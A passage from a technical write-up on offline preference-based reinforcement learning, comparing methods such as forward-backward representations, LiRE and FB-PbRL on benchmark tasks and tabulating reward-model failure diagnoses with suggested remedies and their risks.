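The method's performance depends heavily on what the recordings cover. In the four-room maze, it scored 927 when the goal was in the well-covered top-left room and 6 when the goal was in the bottom-right room, where OPRL scored 53. Its policy maximises Q without imitating the recordings, which suits the varied data an exploring agent collects. On recordings of a robot hand turning a pen, the plain version did not perform well, and Yang and colleagues added extra encoders and a component that imitates the recorded actions.

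On a button-pressing task with 200 human labels, LiRE, which trains a reward model on ranked lists, did about as well as FB-PbRL, which has no separate reward model. LiRE succeeded in 70.0% of attempts and FB-PbRL in 71.2%.

### Matching the remedy to the diagnosis

The control runs described earlier should come before any of these methods, since most of the remedies change only one part of the procedure.

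| Diagnosis | Remedy to try | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model orders clips correctly but gives good and very good steps similar rewards | Ranked lists, the linear formula, or normalising each reward model before averaging | A list hides inconsistent preferences |
| Retrained reward models disagree about steps that affect the policy | New labels on clips where value estimates differ, then pessimism or a lower discount at those steps | The models may share an error and agree on it |
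| IQL favours rare actions that the reward model overrates | A lower $\beta$ or stronger imitation of good trajectories | The policy also misses rare actions that are truly better |
| The reward model's training length or size changes the result greatly | Tuning on held-out labels, or Inverse Preference Learning | The implied reward moves during training |
| Raters judge decisions by regret | Contrastive Preference Learning with a conservative regulariser | Labels based on partial return teach the wrong actions |
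| The recordings are varied but contain little good behaviour | Forward-backward representations | The method fails where the recordings are sparse |
| Every reward model makes the same mistake because an input is missing or the preference model is wrong | Add the input, change the preference model or collect a different kind of feedback | Pessimism and removing the reward network leave the mistake in place |
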